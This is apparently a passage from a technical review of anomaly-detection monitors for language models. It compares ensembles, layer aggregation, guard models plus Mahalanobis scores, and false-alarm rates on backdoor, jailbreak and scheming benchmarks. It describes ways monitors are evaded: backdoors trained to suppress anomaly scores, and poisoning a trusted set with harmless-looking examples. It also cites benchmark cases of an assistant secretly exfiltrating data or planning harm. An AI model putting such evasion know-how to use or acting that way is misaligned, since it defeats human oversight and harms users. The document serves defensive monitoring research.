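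Logistic regression learns the weights for all the scores from labelled anomalies. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) used it to detect images altered to fool a classifier. It combined scores from three detectors at several layers: Mahalanobis distance, a one-class support vector machine, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how data points are spaced around the input. When the training and test images came from the same kind of attack, the combination had the best AUROC in 22 of 24 tests, including one tie.

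The weights did not transfer well to other attacks. When Craighero and colleagues fitted everything on one attack, FGSM, and tested on three others, the combination was best in only 7 of 18 tests. In the worst case, its AUROC was 0.603, while Mahalanobis distance alone reached 0.981. Local intrinsic dimensionality had an AUROC of 0.315 in that test, well below chance, and the combination presumably gave it a large weight. Lee and colleagues' layer weights, described earlier, had the same weakness. Learned weights are therefore a good choice for a known attack but risky otherwise.

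### Combining layers

The same rules apply when the scores come from one detector fitted at many layers. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* tests them on text classifiers from the BERT family, with more than 180 pairs of normal and anomalous datasets in four languages. Its main idea is to fit a second anomaly detector to the lists of layer scores from normal inputs, then use it to score each new input's list.

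The table gives average AUROCs for three ways of scoring each layer. Cosine similarity compares the input's direction with that of its closest training example. Depth measures how central the input is when the data are projected onto many random directions. An isolation forest, one of the second detectors, splits the data at random and scores a point by how few splits separate it from the rest.

| How the layers are combined | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity | Depth |
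|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Mean over layers | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Second detector: Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Second detector: isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Second detector: depth | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

Averaging across layers made Mahalanobis distance much worse but improved cosine similarity and depth. This is most likely because Mahalanobis distances can be much larger at some layers than at others, so those layers dominate a raw mean. Cosine similarity and depth have fixed ranges, so every layer counts about equally. The isolation forest is the only second detector that beat the last layer's score alone for all three scores, which makes it a safer default than the combination that reached 0.99.

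Anyone who uses this method should compute the normal lists from held-out examples. With cosine similarity, for instance, a training example's closest match is itself.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* applies a similar two-stage design to language models:

1. Take the layer-to-layer differences described earlier, at the last token of the prompt.
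2. Compute a diagonal Mahalanobis distance for each difference, which gives one distance per layer.
3. Convert each layer's distance to a z-score.
4. Compute a second Mahalanobis distance on the list of z-scores, using a full covariance matrix with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage.

The second covariance matrix has only 28 to 48 rows, one per layer, so 200 normal examples and some shrinkage are enough to estimate it. Monitored models ran within 0.1% of their normal speed.

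The second distance takes account of correlations between layers. Suppose two layers' z-scores have a correlation of 0.8. If both z-scores are 2, the squared distance is 4.4. If one is 2 and the other is 0, it is 11.1, even though less has changed. The method is most sensitive to breaks in the normal pattern. A rise that follows the pattern scores lower than it would if the layers were independent, although the paper argues that the method catches misbehaviour spread across correlated layers. The method also treats an unusually low layer score as suspicious, which an average would not.

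The paper compares the full method with a detector that uses only the third-from-last layer. The table gives the share of backdoor attacks missed, averaged over 14 backdoors, and the false positive rate.

| Model | Attacks missed, third-from-last layer | Attacks missed, all layers | False positive rate, third-from-last layer | False positive rate, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.7% | 9.4% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
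| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.2% | 0.9% | 13.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.2% | 6.8% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Using all the layers made a large difference only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the most informative layer was often in the middle of the network. The false positive rate was higher with all the layers on every model, so part of the improvement on Qwen2.5-14B may reflect a looser threshold. Combining layers is still useful when a builder doesn't know which layer will be most informative, because they can't rule out a case like Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3, a neural network trained on layer scores from other, labelled attacks missed 5.6% of attacks instead of 9.4%.

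The method also detected 92% to 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted AI, and every prompt injection that used ordinary text. It detected a smaller share of injections that put malicious code in a question about code (43% on Llama-3).

All these results come with many false alarms. In the jailbreak tests, the false positive rate reached 22%, more than twice the 10% target. The method has no separate calibration set, so it leaves out each of the 200 examples in turn, refits the second covariance matrix on the other 199, and scores the example it left out.

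The paper attributes the excess to the small sample, but chance alone should push the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and the rate was below 10% for only 2 of the 56 backdoored models. One unrepresentative sample shared by all the models could explain this, but so could the procedure, which, as described, doesn't refit the means and standard deviations in step 2. The example being scored has therefore still influenced them. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, this would make the squared distances of the calibration examples about 2% too low on average, or nearly one standard deviation. The effect is probably smaller with real activations, whose coordinates are correlated, but refitting both stages would remove it.

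Combining layers also makes the monitor harder to evade. In one experiment, an attacker who knew the method trained three backdoors into Llama-3 while penalising high anomaly scores. At a moderate penalty, 35% to 98.5% of attacks got past the single-layer detector, while 0% to 15.5% got past the full method. But at a stronger penalty, one of the three backdoors got past the full method 76.5% of the time.

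## When an ensemble has beaten its best member

An any-vote ensemble never catches fewer anomalies than its best member, because the other detectors can only add alarms. This is weak evidence in its favour, since lowering the best member's threshold also adds alarms. A fairer test compares the two at the same false positive rate. Even that is slightly unfair to the ensemble, because a builder with only normal data can't tell which member will turn out best, and an ensemble that stays close to the best member on every anomaly may be safer than guessing which detector to use. But if an ensemble falls well below its best member, some of the other members are making it worse.

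### Four detectors and any-vote

SafetyNet, Chaudhary and Barez's any-vote ensemble, combines PCA, an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and Mahalanobis distance. Its PCA score is the Euclidean distance from the mean within the subspace of the top components, not the reconstruction error. Like T², this score excludes everything outside that subspace, but it doesn't divide by the variance of normal data along each component, so the first few components dominate it.

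The simplest test used thresholds of μ + 2σ on models with a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT". The first five rows of the table show the share of triggered examples that each detector flagged.

| | Llama-2 7B, attention | Llama-2 7B, activations | Llama-3 8B, attention | Llama-3 8B, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 27% | 19% | 19% | 4% |
| Variational autoencoder | 18% | 23% | 3% | 92% |
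| Mahalanobis distance | 24% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Autoencoder | 89% | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| SafetyNet | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest AUROC of any member | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of SafetyNet | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Chaudhary and Barez call the percentages "accuracy", but they must be recall. A detector that classified every example correctly would have an AUROC of 1 and no false positives. Mahalanobis distance on Llama-2 activations has an AUROC of 0.85 and, according to a figure caption, a false positive rate of 25.5%.

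On activations, SafetyNet's ensemble clearly did not beat its best member. Mahalanobis distance already caught every triggered example in both models, so the other three detectors could add only false alarms. The ensemble's false-alarm rate can be roughly estimated from its AUROC. If a detector flags every anomaly and a share f of normal examples, every anomaly outscores every unflagged normal example, so the AUROC is at least 1 − f. Assuming SafetyNet's recall and AUROC describe the same voting rule, it flagged at least 29% of normal examples on Llama-2 and 34% on Llama-3. If the AUROC was computed from the yes-or-no alarms rather than from a continuous score, the rates were 58% and 68%.

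Even the false positive rates for Mahalanobis distance alone, 25.5% on Llama-2 and 21% on Llama-3, are higher than a threshold of μ + 2σ should allow, because at most 20% of any distribution lies above that point. Either the normal test examples differed from those used to set the threshold, or the threshold used was lower than the one stated.

SafetyNet's ensemble had higher recall than its best member, the autoencoder, only on Llama-2 attention patterns (93% versus 89%). The other three detectors caught roughly a third of what the autoencoder missed. But their AUROCs on those patterns were close to chance (0.43 to 0.56), so they may have been flagging normal and anomalous inputs at similar rates. The autoencoder alone might have caught as many with a lower threshold.

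The paper's main results look much better, but they conflict with these. In them, SafetyNet has an AUROC of 1.00 on the same backdoor in both Llama models. The paper also reports conflicting figures for single detectors. For example, the autoencoder's recall on Llama-2 activations is 23% in one place and 99.9% in another.

The conflict is worse on the sleeper-agent benchmark, where a change of year in the prompt makes the model write vulnerable code. SafetyNet's accuracy there is 79% to 86% in the results, under 38% in the limitations section, and 0% to 24% in an appendix. Even the highest figures may not be evidence of good detection, because the threshold was only μ + 0.5σ. At that threshold, an ensemble that flags an input when any of its four detectors does can flag most normal inputs. Beatrix, an older detector that Chaudhary and Barez tested for comparison, flagged 59% to 66% of the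 harmful examples, but its AUROC was about 0.5, so it probably flagged normal examples about as often.

The paper's main argument for an ensemble is that no single detector applied to attention patterns worked reliably across models trained to evade monitoring, although Mahalanobis distance applied to activations did.

### Adding anomaly scores to a guard model

Feng and colleagues offer much better evidence, because they compare monitors at the same false positive rate of 1%. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), consists of the restricted training data described earlier and seven test sets of failures that don't appear in that data. In one set, for example, the assistant emails a user's data to a third party while answering a question about prime numbers, and never mentions the email. In another, its private reasoning contains a plan to harm the user.

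The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The perplexity score comes from a second language model trained on safe conversations, and Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's own activations.

| Kind of failure | Guard model | Five guard models | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
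| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Invented tools or hidden errors | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
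| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average without the familiar kind | 31.3% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Combining five guard models worked slightly worse than using one, because they make nearly the same mistakes. Mahalanobis distance measures a different property of the same activations, and adding it improved recall on every kind of failure, especially jailbreaks.

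Adding perplexity as well raised the average by only about one percentage point and reduced recall on four of the eight kinds of failure. Recall on hidden tool use fell from 8.5% to 2.2%, below the 2.8% that the guard model reached alone. Averaging the two anomaly scores is the likely cause, because perplexity barely responds to a few unusual tokens and so dilutes the Mahalanobis score.

The same pattern mostly holds for the other guard models they trained. The next table gives average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds.

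| Base model | Guard model | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.2% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 24.7% | 26.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 27.9% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 34.6% | 37.1% | 37.0% |

Adding Mahalanobis distance improved the guard model every time, by 3 to 9 percentage points. Combining the guard model with both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity beat the better of the two pairs (the guard model plus one score) on four of the six models, but by more than about one point only on the smallest Qwen model. On Gemma 2 27B, adding perplexity removed nearly all of the gain from Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance also takes much less computation, because the guard model has already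 computed the activations, while perplexity requires running another language model on the whole conversation. A builder who already has a guard model should therefore add Mahalanobis distance first, and add perplexity only if tests show a clear benefit.

Feng and colleagues don't report recall for Mahalanobis distance or perplexity alone, so this isn't quite a comparison with the best member. The guard model is very likely the best member on familiar harms, since it was trained on labelled examples of them. On jailbreaks or scheming, Mahalanobis distance alone might conceivably do as well as the combination.

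The gain also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both anomaly scores raised average recall over all eight kinds only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%, but adding perplexity as well lowered it to 50.2%. The 1% figures in this comparison differ slightly from those in the main results, so small differences here are unreliable. These false positive rates apply to familiar safe conversations; on harmless conversations in Swahili, adding Mahalanobis distance caused far more false alarms.

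A member that catches nothing by itself can still improve a weighted sum. Feng and colleagues asked a general instruction-following model how certain it was about each conversation's safety. With Gemma 2 27B, this score caught none of the unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate, yet adding it to the guard score raised average recall over all eight kinds from 40.4% to 42.4%. Perhaps some safe conversations received the most extreme ratings, which would make a strict threshold useless. A weighted sum can still use milder ratings to flag borderline conversations, whereas any-vote would have gained nothing from the score at that threshold. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, the same addition lowered average recall from 29.3% to 28.3%.

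When labelled examples are available, training one model on all of them can work better than an ensemble. Feng and colleagues trained seven guard models, each with one of seven unfamiliar kinds of failure added to its training data. For each kind, they counted the conversations flagged by any of the six models that had not trained on it, and compared this "any-vote" with a single guard model trained on the other six kinds together. The any-vote had an advantage, because six models that each have a 1% false positive rate can together flag up to 6% of safe conversations. On Gemma 2 9B, the single model still caught more scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and more hidden tool use (40.7% against 23.5%), but the any-vote caught more jailbreaks (68.6% against 61.2%).

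### Merging distance and direction into one score

A detector can also combine two measurements in a single formula. Johnston and colleagues did this on the "quirky" models with a score called quantum entropy, adapted from Spectre, a backdoor defence that Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021. The score requires an unlabelled batch of test examples containing a mix of normal and anomalous ones.

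1. Rescale the test activations using the trusted covariance, so that normal activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. This is called whitening.
2. Find the principal components of the rescaled test activations. A variance well above 1 along a component suggests that the test batch contains something the trusted set lacks.
3. Score each example by its squared distance from the trusted mean, with more weight on the components that have excess variance.

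In the usual form of the score, a component with variance v gets the weight

exp(α (v − 1) / (v_max − 1)),

where v_max is the largest variance. At α = 0, every weight is 1 and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As α grows, the score depends more and more on the top component alone.

This can almost eliminate dilution. Suppose there are 4,096 directions and half of the test examples are shifted by 10 standard deviations along one of them. The shift adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, which has a standard deviation of about 90 on normal examples. In the test batch, the variance along the shifted direction is 26, so with α = 4 that direction gets a weight of about 55 and the others get about 1. The shift then adds about 5,500 to a score whose standard deviation is about 120.

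On Mistral, quantum entropy had an average AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the averages were 0.791 and 0.741. Quantum entropy's access to the test batch can't fully explain its lead. Another score uses the same information by fitting one Gaussian to the trusted set and one to the test batch, then comparing how likely an example is under each, but it reached only 0.828 on Mistral.

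The Mistral gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the 0.936 seems to come from scores combined across layers, while the 0.816 seems to be an average over single layers. When both methods used single layers, quantum entropy's advantage was 0.03 on addition and multiplication, 0.04 on modular addition and 0.08 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. These gains are roughly similar to the 0.05 gain on Llama.

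The extra direction would also be much harder to detect in deployment, because real anomalies are rare. If one test example in 1,000 had the shift described above, the variance along that direction would be 1.1 instead of 26. With 10,000 test examples, sampling noise alone produces variances of up to about 2.7 in some directions, so the real shift would not stand out. Quantum entropy therefore suits a review of stored conversations suspected of containing many anomalies of the same kind, but it is a poor fit for catching the first anomaly as it happens.

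### Small gains on known backdoors and attacks

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, combine Mahalanobis distance with a measure of how activations change between layers. They subtract each layer's activation from the next and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. The singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of that matrix measure how far the differences extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The spectral score is

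s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …).

The spectral score equals 1 if every layer moves the activation along the same line, and 0.1 if the movement is spread evenly over ten perpendicular directions. Hu and colleagues expect a backdoor trigger to push activations mostly along one line, which would raise the score. They convert the Mahalanobis distance and the spectral score to z-scores and add them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

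The tests used four language models that classify the sentiment or topic of short texts. The backdoor triggers were a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure and a Biblical writing style. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered inputs and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The best competing method, which counts neurons with values outside their normal range, missed 32.5% and flagged 5.2%.

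An ensemble that includes the spectral score could beat a competitor even if that score contributed nothing. The table gives the AUROC on one sentiment dataset, first without the score and then with it.

| Backdoor | BERT | BART | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.999, 1.000 | 0.857, 0.993 | 0.956, 0.944 |
| Fixed sentence | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.987, 0.990 | 0.982, 0.979 |
| Biblical style | 0.881, 0.881 | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.994, 0.994 |
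| Unusual structure | 0.893, 0.903 | 0.973, 0.973 | 0.918, 0.929 |

Before rounding, the combination is ahead in 10 of the 12 cases, but most of the differences are negligible. The exception is the rare-word backdoor in BART, without which the average gain is about 0.001. That one case may still justify the second score, since it takes little computation and prevented a serious failure. But adding it slightly reduced the AUROC on two of the four Llama backdoors, and Hu and colleagues found that giving it much more weight often made detection worse. They chose the weight of 0.9 after comparing results on these same backdoors, which probably makes the combination look a little better than it would on new ones.

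Choosing the right layers mattered more. Hu and colleagues compute Mahalanobis distance at only the three layers where clean examples of different classes are most clearly separated. Across the same 12 cases, the average AUROC was 0.965 with these three layers and 0.894 with all layers. The method needs no examples of the backdoor, but it needs clean examples labelled by class, and an assistant that handles open-ended requests has no such examples.

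ENAD, the logistic-regression ensemble that Craighero and colleagues built to detect altered images, shows that an ensemble needs well-chosen weights. When ENAD was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC was on average only 0.010 higher than the best member's. The gains were largest on the hardest attacks, reaching 0.041. When it was trained on one attack and tested on others, its AUROC was on average 0.035 lower than the best member's. Much of that deficit comes from one very poor result, but even without it the average deficit was 0.014.

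This happened even though the members caught different images. Craighero and colleagues found many altered images that either the one-class SVM or Mahalanobis distance detected, but not both. Such differences make an improvement possible but don't guarantee it, because the combination rule still has to give enough weight to whichever member detects the anomaly, even when the builder hasn't seen that kind of anomaly before.

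### A signal from outside the activations

An anomaly that leaves the activations looking normal can evade every activation detector in an ensemble. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* instead tests whether small changes to the model's parameters affect its behavior on a new example in the same way as on trusted examples.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model. The sampling procedure favours copies that still do well on the trusted examples.
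2. Measure each copy's loss on every trusted example.
3. Measure each copy's loss on the new example, using the original model's output as the correct answer.
4. Compute the correlation between the new example's losses and each trusted example's losses, and average the correlations. A low average suggests that the output came from an unusual mechanism.

Here is an invented example with five copies and one trusted example.

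| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 | Correlation with trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on trusted example | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Loss on a normal input | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.99 |
| Loss on a backdoored input | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Changes that hurt the trusted example also hurt the normal input, which suggests that both rely on the same parts of the model. The backdoored input responds to different changes. The paper's theoretical argument is that a hidden mechanism has to rely on parameters that have little effect on normal behaviour, because otherwise it would damage that behaviour and somebody would notice.

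The paper compares this method with four activation detectors: Mahalanobis distance with and without normalised lengths, a variational autoencoder, and TED, which analyses the shape of the data across layers. The backdoors make a language model reply with a hostile sentence. Most respond to a single word, but one responds to any user biography that describes a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs.

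| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Variational autoencoder | Best of the four activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| One word, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| One word, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
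| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to avoid activation detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Functional attribution was the best detector in every test. The activation detectors did nearly as well on a fully trained one-word backdoor, but Mahalanobis distance was close to chance on the software-engineer backdoor, even though the model followed it almost perfectly. That backdoor's trigger is a fact the model has to infer from ordinary text, so a triggered prompt contains nothing odd.

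With results like these, an ensemble could hardly beat its best member on accuracy, but combining functional attribution with an activation detector could reduce computation. Mahalanobis distance needs only the activations from a single run, while functional attribution needs repeated runs and gradient computations. The paper suggests running an activation detector with a low threshold first, then running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. It leaves testing such ensembles to future work.

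This arrangement is the opposite of any-vote, because an input raises an alarm only if both detectors flag it. The false positive rate falls, but the second detector can't recover anything the first one misses. Suppose the first stage is a Mahalanobis detector that sends 20% of normal inputs to the second stage, and its scores are Gaussian with the same spread on normal and triggered inputs. An AUROC of 0.943, as on the fully trained one-word backdoor in Gemma, means that about 92% of triggered inputs reach the second stage. At 0.554, as on the software-engineer backdoor, only about 26% do. The first stage would then discard most of the attacks that functional attribution is best suited to catching. A builder without enough compute to run functional attribution on every input could also run it on a random sample of the inputs the first stage classifies as normal, which would give at least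 some warning that attacks are getting through.

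## False alarms on harmless novelty and changing data

Most of the unusual inputs that reach a deployed monitor are harmless. Feng and colleagues measured the false alarms such inputs can cause on MOOD, the benchmark on which Mahalanobis distance improved their guard models. They machine-translated 500 safe conversations of a familiar kind into Swahili and ran the monitors built on Gemma 2 9B on the translations, using the usual thresholds, which flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

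| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples in the trusted set | 7.6% |

The 20 added examples left average recall on unsafe conversations at 44.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can "very easily" remove such false alarms after verifying that the conversations are harmless. That is fair for Swahili, where all the false alarms share one obvious cause, but somebody still has to read enough of them to find it. The false-alarm rate of 7.6% is also nearly eight times the rate on familiar conversations.

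It may seem odd that 20 examples can make such a difference to a detector fitted on tens of thousands. Suppose that Swahili shifts activations by D standard deviations along one direction, and that a share p of the trusted set is in Swahili. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to about 1 + pD², so the shift now adds

D² / (1 + pD²)

to M² instead of D². However large D is, this is less than 1/p. With 20 Swahili examples in a trusted set of 40,000, the limit is 2,000. Feng and colleagues' distances typically range from 50 to 100, or 2,500 to 10,000 when squared, so an extra 2,000 could easily pass as ordinary variation.

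### What an addition can hide

The same arithmetic applies if a reviewer mistakes harmful examples for harmless ones. Twenty similar harmful conversations would have their anomaly scores reduced as much as the Swahili ones. In a trusted set of 200, a single harmful conversation would lower the limit to 200, a tenth of the figure above.

PCA can fail more abruptly. If the added examples raise the variance along their direction above that of the weakest retained component, PCA retains that direction instead, and deviations along it no longer add to the reconstruction error.

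Even a correct addition makes the detector less sensitive to everything that shifts activations the same way. Before the addition, it would probably have flagged a harmful conversation in Swahili just for being in Swahili. Feng and colleagues translated only safe conversations, so their test doesn't show how many harmful ones the refitted detector would catch. Giving Swahili its own mean, as in the detectors with several clusters, might preserve more sensitivity than widening a single Gaussian, but they didn't try it.

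An attacker can exploit this process. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that anomaly detectors in changing environments need regular retraining, and that an attacker can inject specially made examples to get a malicious input classified as benign. With a language model, those examples could be strange but harmless conversations. A careful reviewer would approve them, and the detector would then stop flagging the same strangeness in a harmful conversation. Builders should therefore limit how many training examples come from any one user, record each example's source, and retest the detector on known harmful examples after every refit.

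### When the correct answers change

SciQ, the dataset of science questions given to the "quirky" language models, provides another example of harmless change. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions used as trusted data and "false" for over 99% of the harder test questions.

Johnston and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on SciQ with Mistral, slightly worse than guessing. The best detector fitted only on trusted data reached 0.642.

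The reversal could make the faulty answers look more normal than the correct ones. When the correct answer is "false" and the faulty rule disagrees, the rule gives "true", which was the answer in nearly all the trusted examples. But the evidence for this explanation is limited, because the similar reversal in the city-population questions didn't prevent good detection on Mistral.

A calibration set drawn from the same easy questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because its answers would also have been nearly all "true". A builder has to compare both the inputs and the outcomes in the trusted set with those in live traffic. If every trusted example for a coding assistant comes from a session where the tests passed, the detector may flag the first ordinary test failure as an anomaly.

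### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Even if the data doesn't change, most alarms will be false when harm is rare. Suppose that ten of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 45%, which is about the average for the guard model with Mahalanobis distance. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms and four or five true ones. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

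The share of alarms that are correct, or precision, is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate.

| Harmful conversations per million | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10,000 | 0.045% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 20,000 | 9,000 | 9,800 | 48% |

Better recall hardly helps in the first row, because 99.9% of alarms would be false even if the monitor caught all ten harmful conversations. For half the alarms to be correct at 45% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00045%. Setting a quantile threshold that strict requires more than 220,000 calibration examples, and recall would be lower at that threshold.

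Most published tests include far more attacks than a real service would see, which hides this problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read an agent's record of tool calls. In the test sets that mixed normal and anomalous examples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and no evaluation varied that share.

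One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. If half the sessions were attacks, about 80% of its alarms would be correct. If 2% were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct, or about 12 false alarms for every true one.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% with ordinary harmless sessions alone and 3.9% with harmless sessions designed to be difficult. These detectors analyzed tool calls instead of activations, but precision is calculated the same way for any monitor.

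### Slower checks instead of blocking

A false alarm rate of 1% is unacceptable if every alarm blocks a user, and the Swahili test shows that almost all the false alarms can fall on one group. But an alarm is still a good reason to look more closely at a conversation. In the example with ten harmful conversations, an alarm raises the chance that a conversation is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,200.

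Suppose a slower check clears 99.9% of the harmless conversations sent to it and confirms 90% of the harmful ones. That would leave ten of the 10,000 false alarms and four true ones, and a person can review 14 cases. The slower check may do worse in practice because the conversations it receives are unusual, and it can't recover the five or six harmful conversations that raised no alarm.

Anthropic uses this arrangement with classifiers trained on labelled examples. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the first classifier can flag far more exchanges because these are "escalated rather than refused". In one version, it sent about 10% of traffic to a second classifier that used roughly three times as much compute. In a later version, which starts with a linear probe on the model's activations, the whole system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.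 *Exstill* (2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI for biological misuse, in which a fast topic classifier passes cases to a reasoning model that decides whether the user can see the response.

Google DeepMind's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), uses two thresholds. It accepts an input if the probe's score is low, flags it if the score is high, and sends the rest to a larger model. Consulting the larger model 8% of the time gave a lower error rate than using the probe or the larger model alone, though the error bars were wide. An anomaly detector shouldn't copy the upper threshold, because a very high Mahalanobis distance may only mean that the input is in Swahili, whereas a very high score from a probe trained on harmful examples suggests harm.

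Another option, when a detector flags an agent's run, is to redo the work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) rolled flagged runs back to the last step that gathered facts and continued from there. This recovered 45% of failed runs, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled, and took about one extra model call per run. With this approach, a false alarm wastes some computation but doesn't stop the user's task.

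### Long agent runs

Scoring every step of an agent's run makes a false alarm more likely during the run, just as scoring every token does. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false positive rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps. Real steps are correlated, so the chance over ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, and it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone.

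The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, by setting the threshold from the highest score in each normal run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent by limiting the share of safe sequences that raise any alarm. On maths problems, its single threshold detected wrong solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than more elaborate statistical tests did.

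But each run then counts as only one calibration example, however many steps it has. Gao shows that it takes at least 59 independent normal runs to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. For a rate of at most 1%, the same formula gives 299 runs.

Gao tested probes trained on labelled examples to predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts, but at the threshold meant for 5% false alarms per case, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors had thresholds meant for 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0%. Chance alone would rarely cause such a large excess, so the calibration tasks probably differed from the test tasks. On a set of web tasks, Gao set no threshold because there were only 23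 independent normal examples, too few to support even a 10% threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms on these tasks because it couldn't raise any alarms without a threshold.

A high threshold on single steps can miss a problem that builds up slowly. Dubey's monitor, fitted only on healthy runs, addresses this with a running total called CUSUM:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ).

Here zₜ is the z-score of step t, and κ is an allowance that pulls the total back towards zero on normal steps. With κ = 0.5, a single step with a z-score of 4 raises the total to 3.5, while twenty steps with a z-score of 1 raise it to 10. Dubey sets the threshold using the highest total in each healthy run. The monitor, which uses text and other records of the run instead of activations, detected more failures than a Mahalanobis detector with no memory of earlier steps. The difference was 9 percentage points when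 at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points when at least nine remained.

### When to refit

Changing the model can make a detector useless. Dubey calibrated a monitor on an agent running Qwen2.5 7B, then used it on the same tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the Llama agent's own runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

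Smaller updates to a model can also weaken monitors of its activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, then updated the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The probes for personal information degraded most, perhaps because the features they use lie in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. If so, Mahalanobis distance, which Duan didn't test, should be especially vulnerable, because it gives those directions so much weight.

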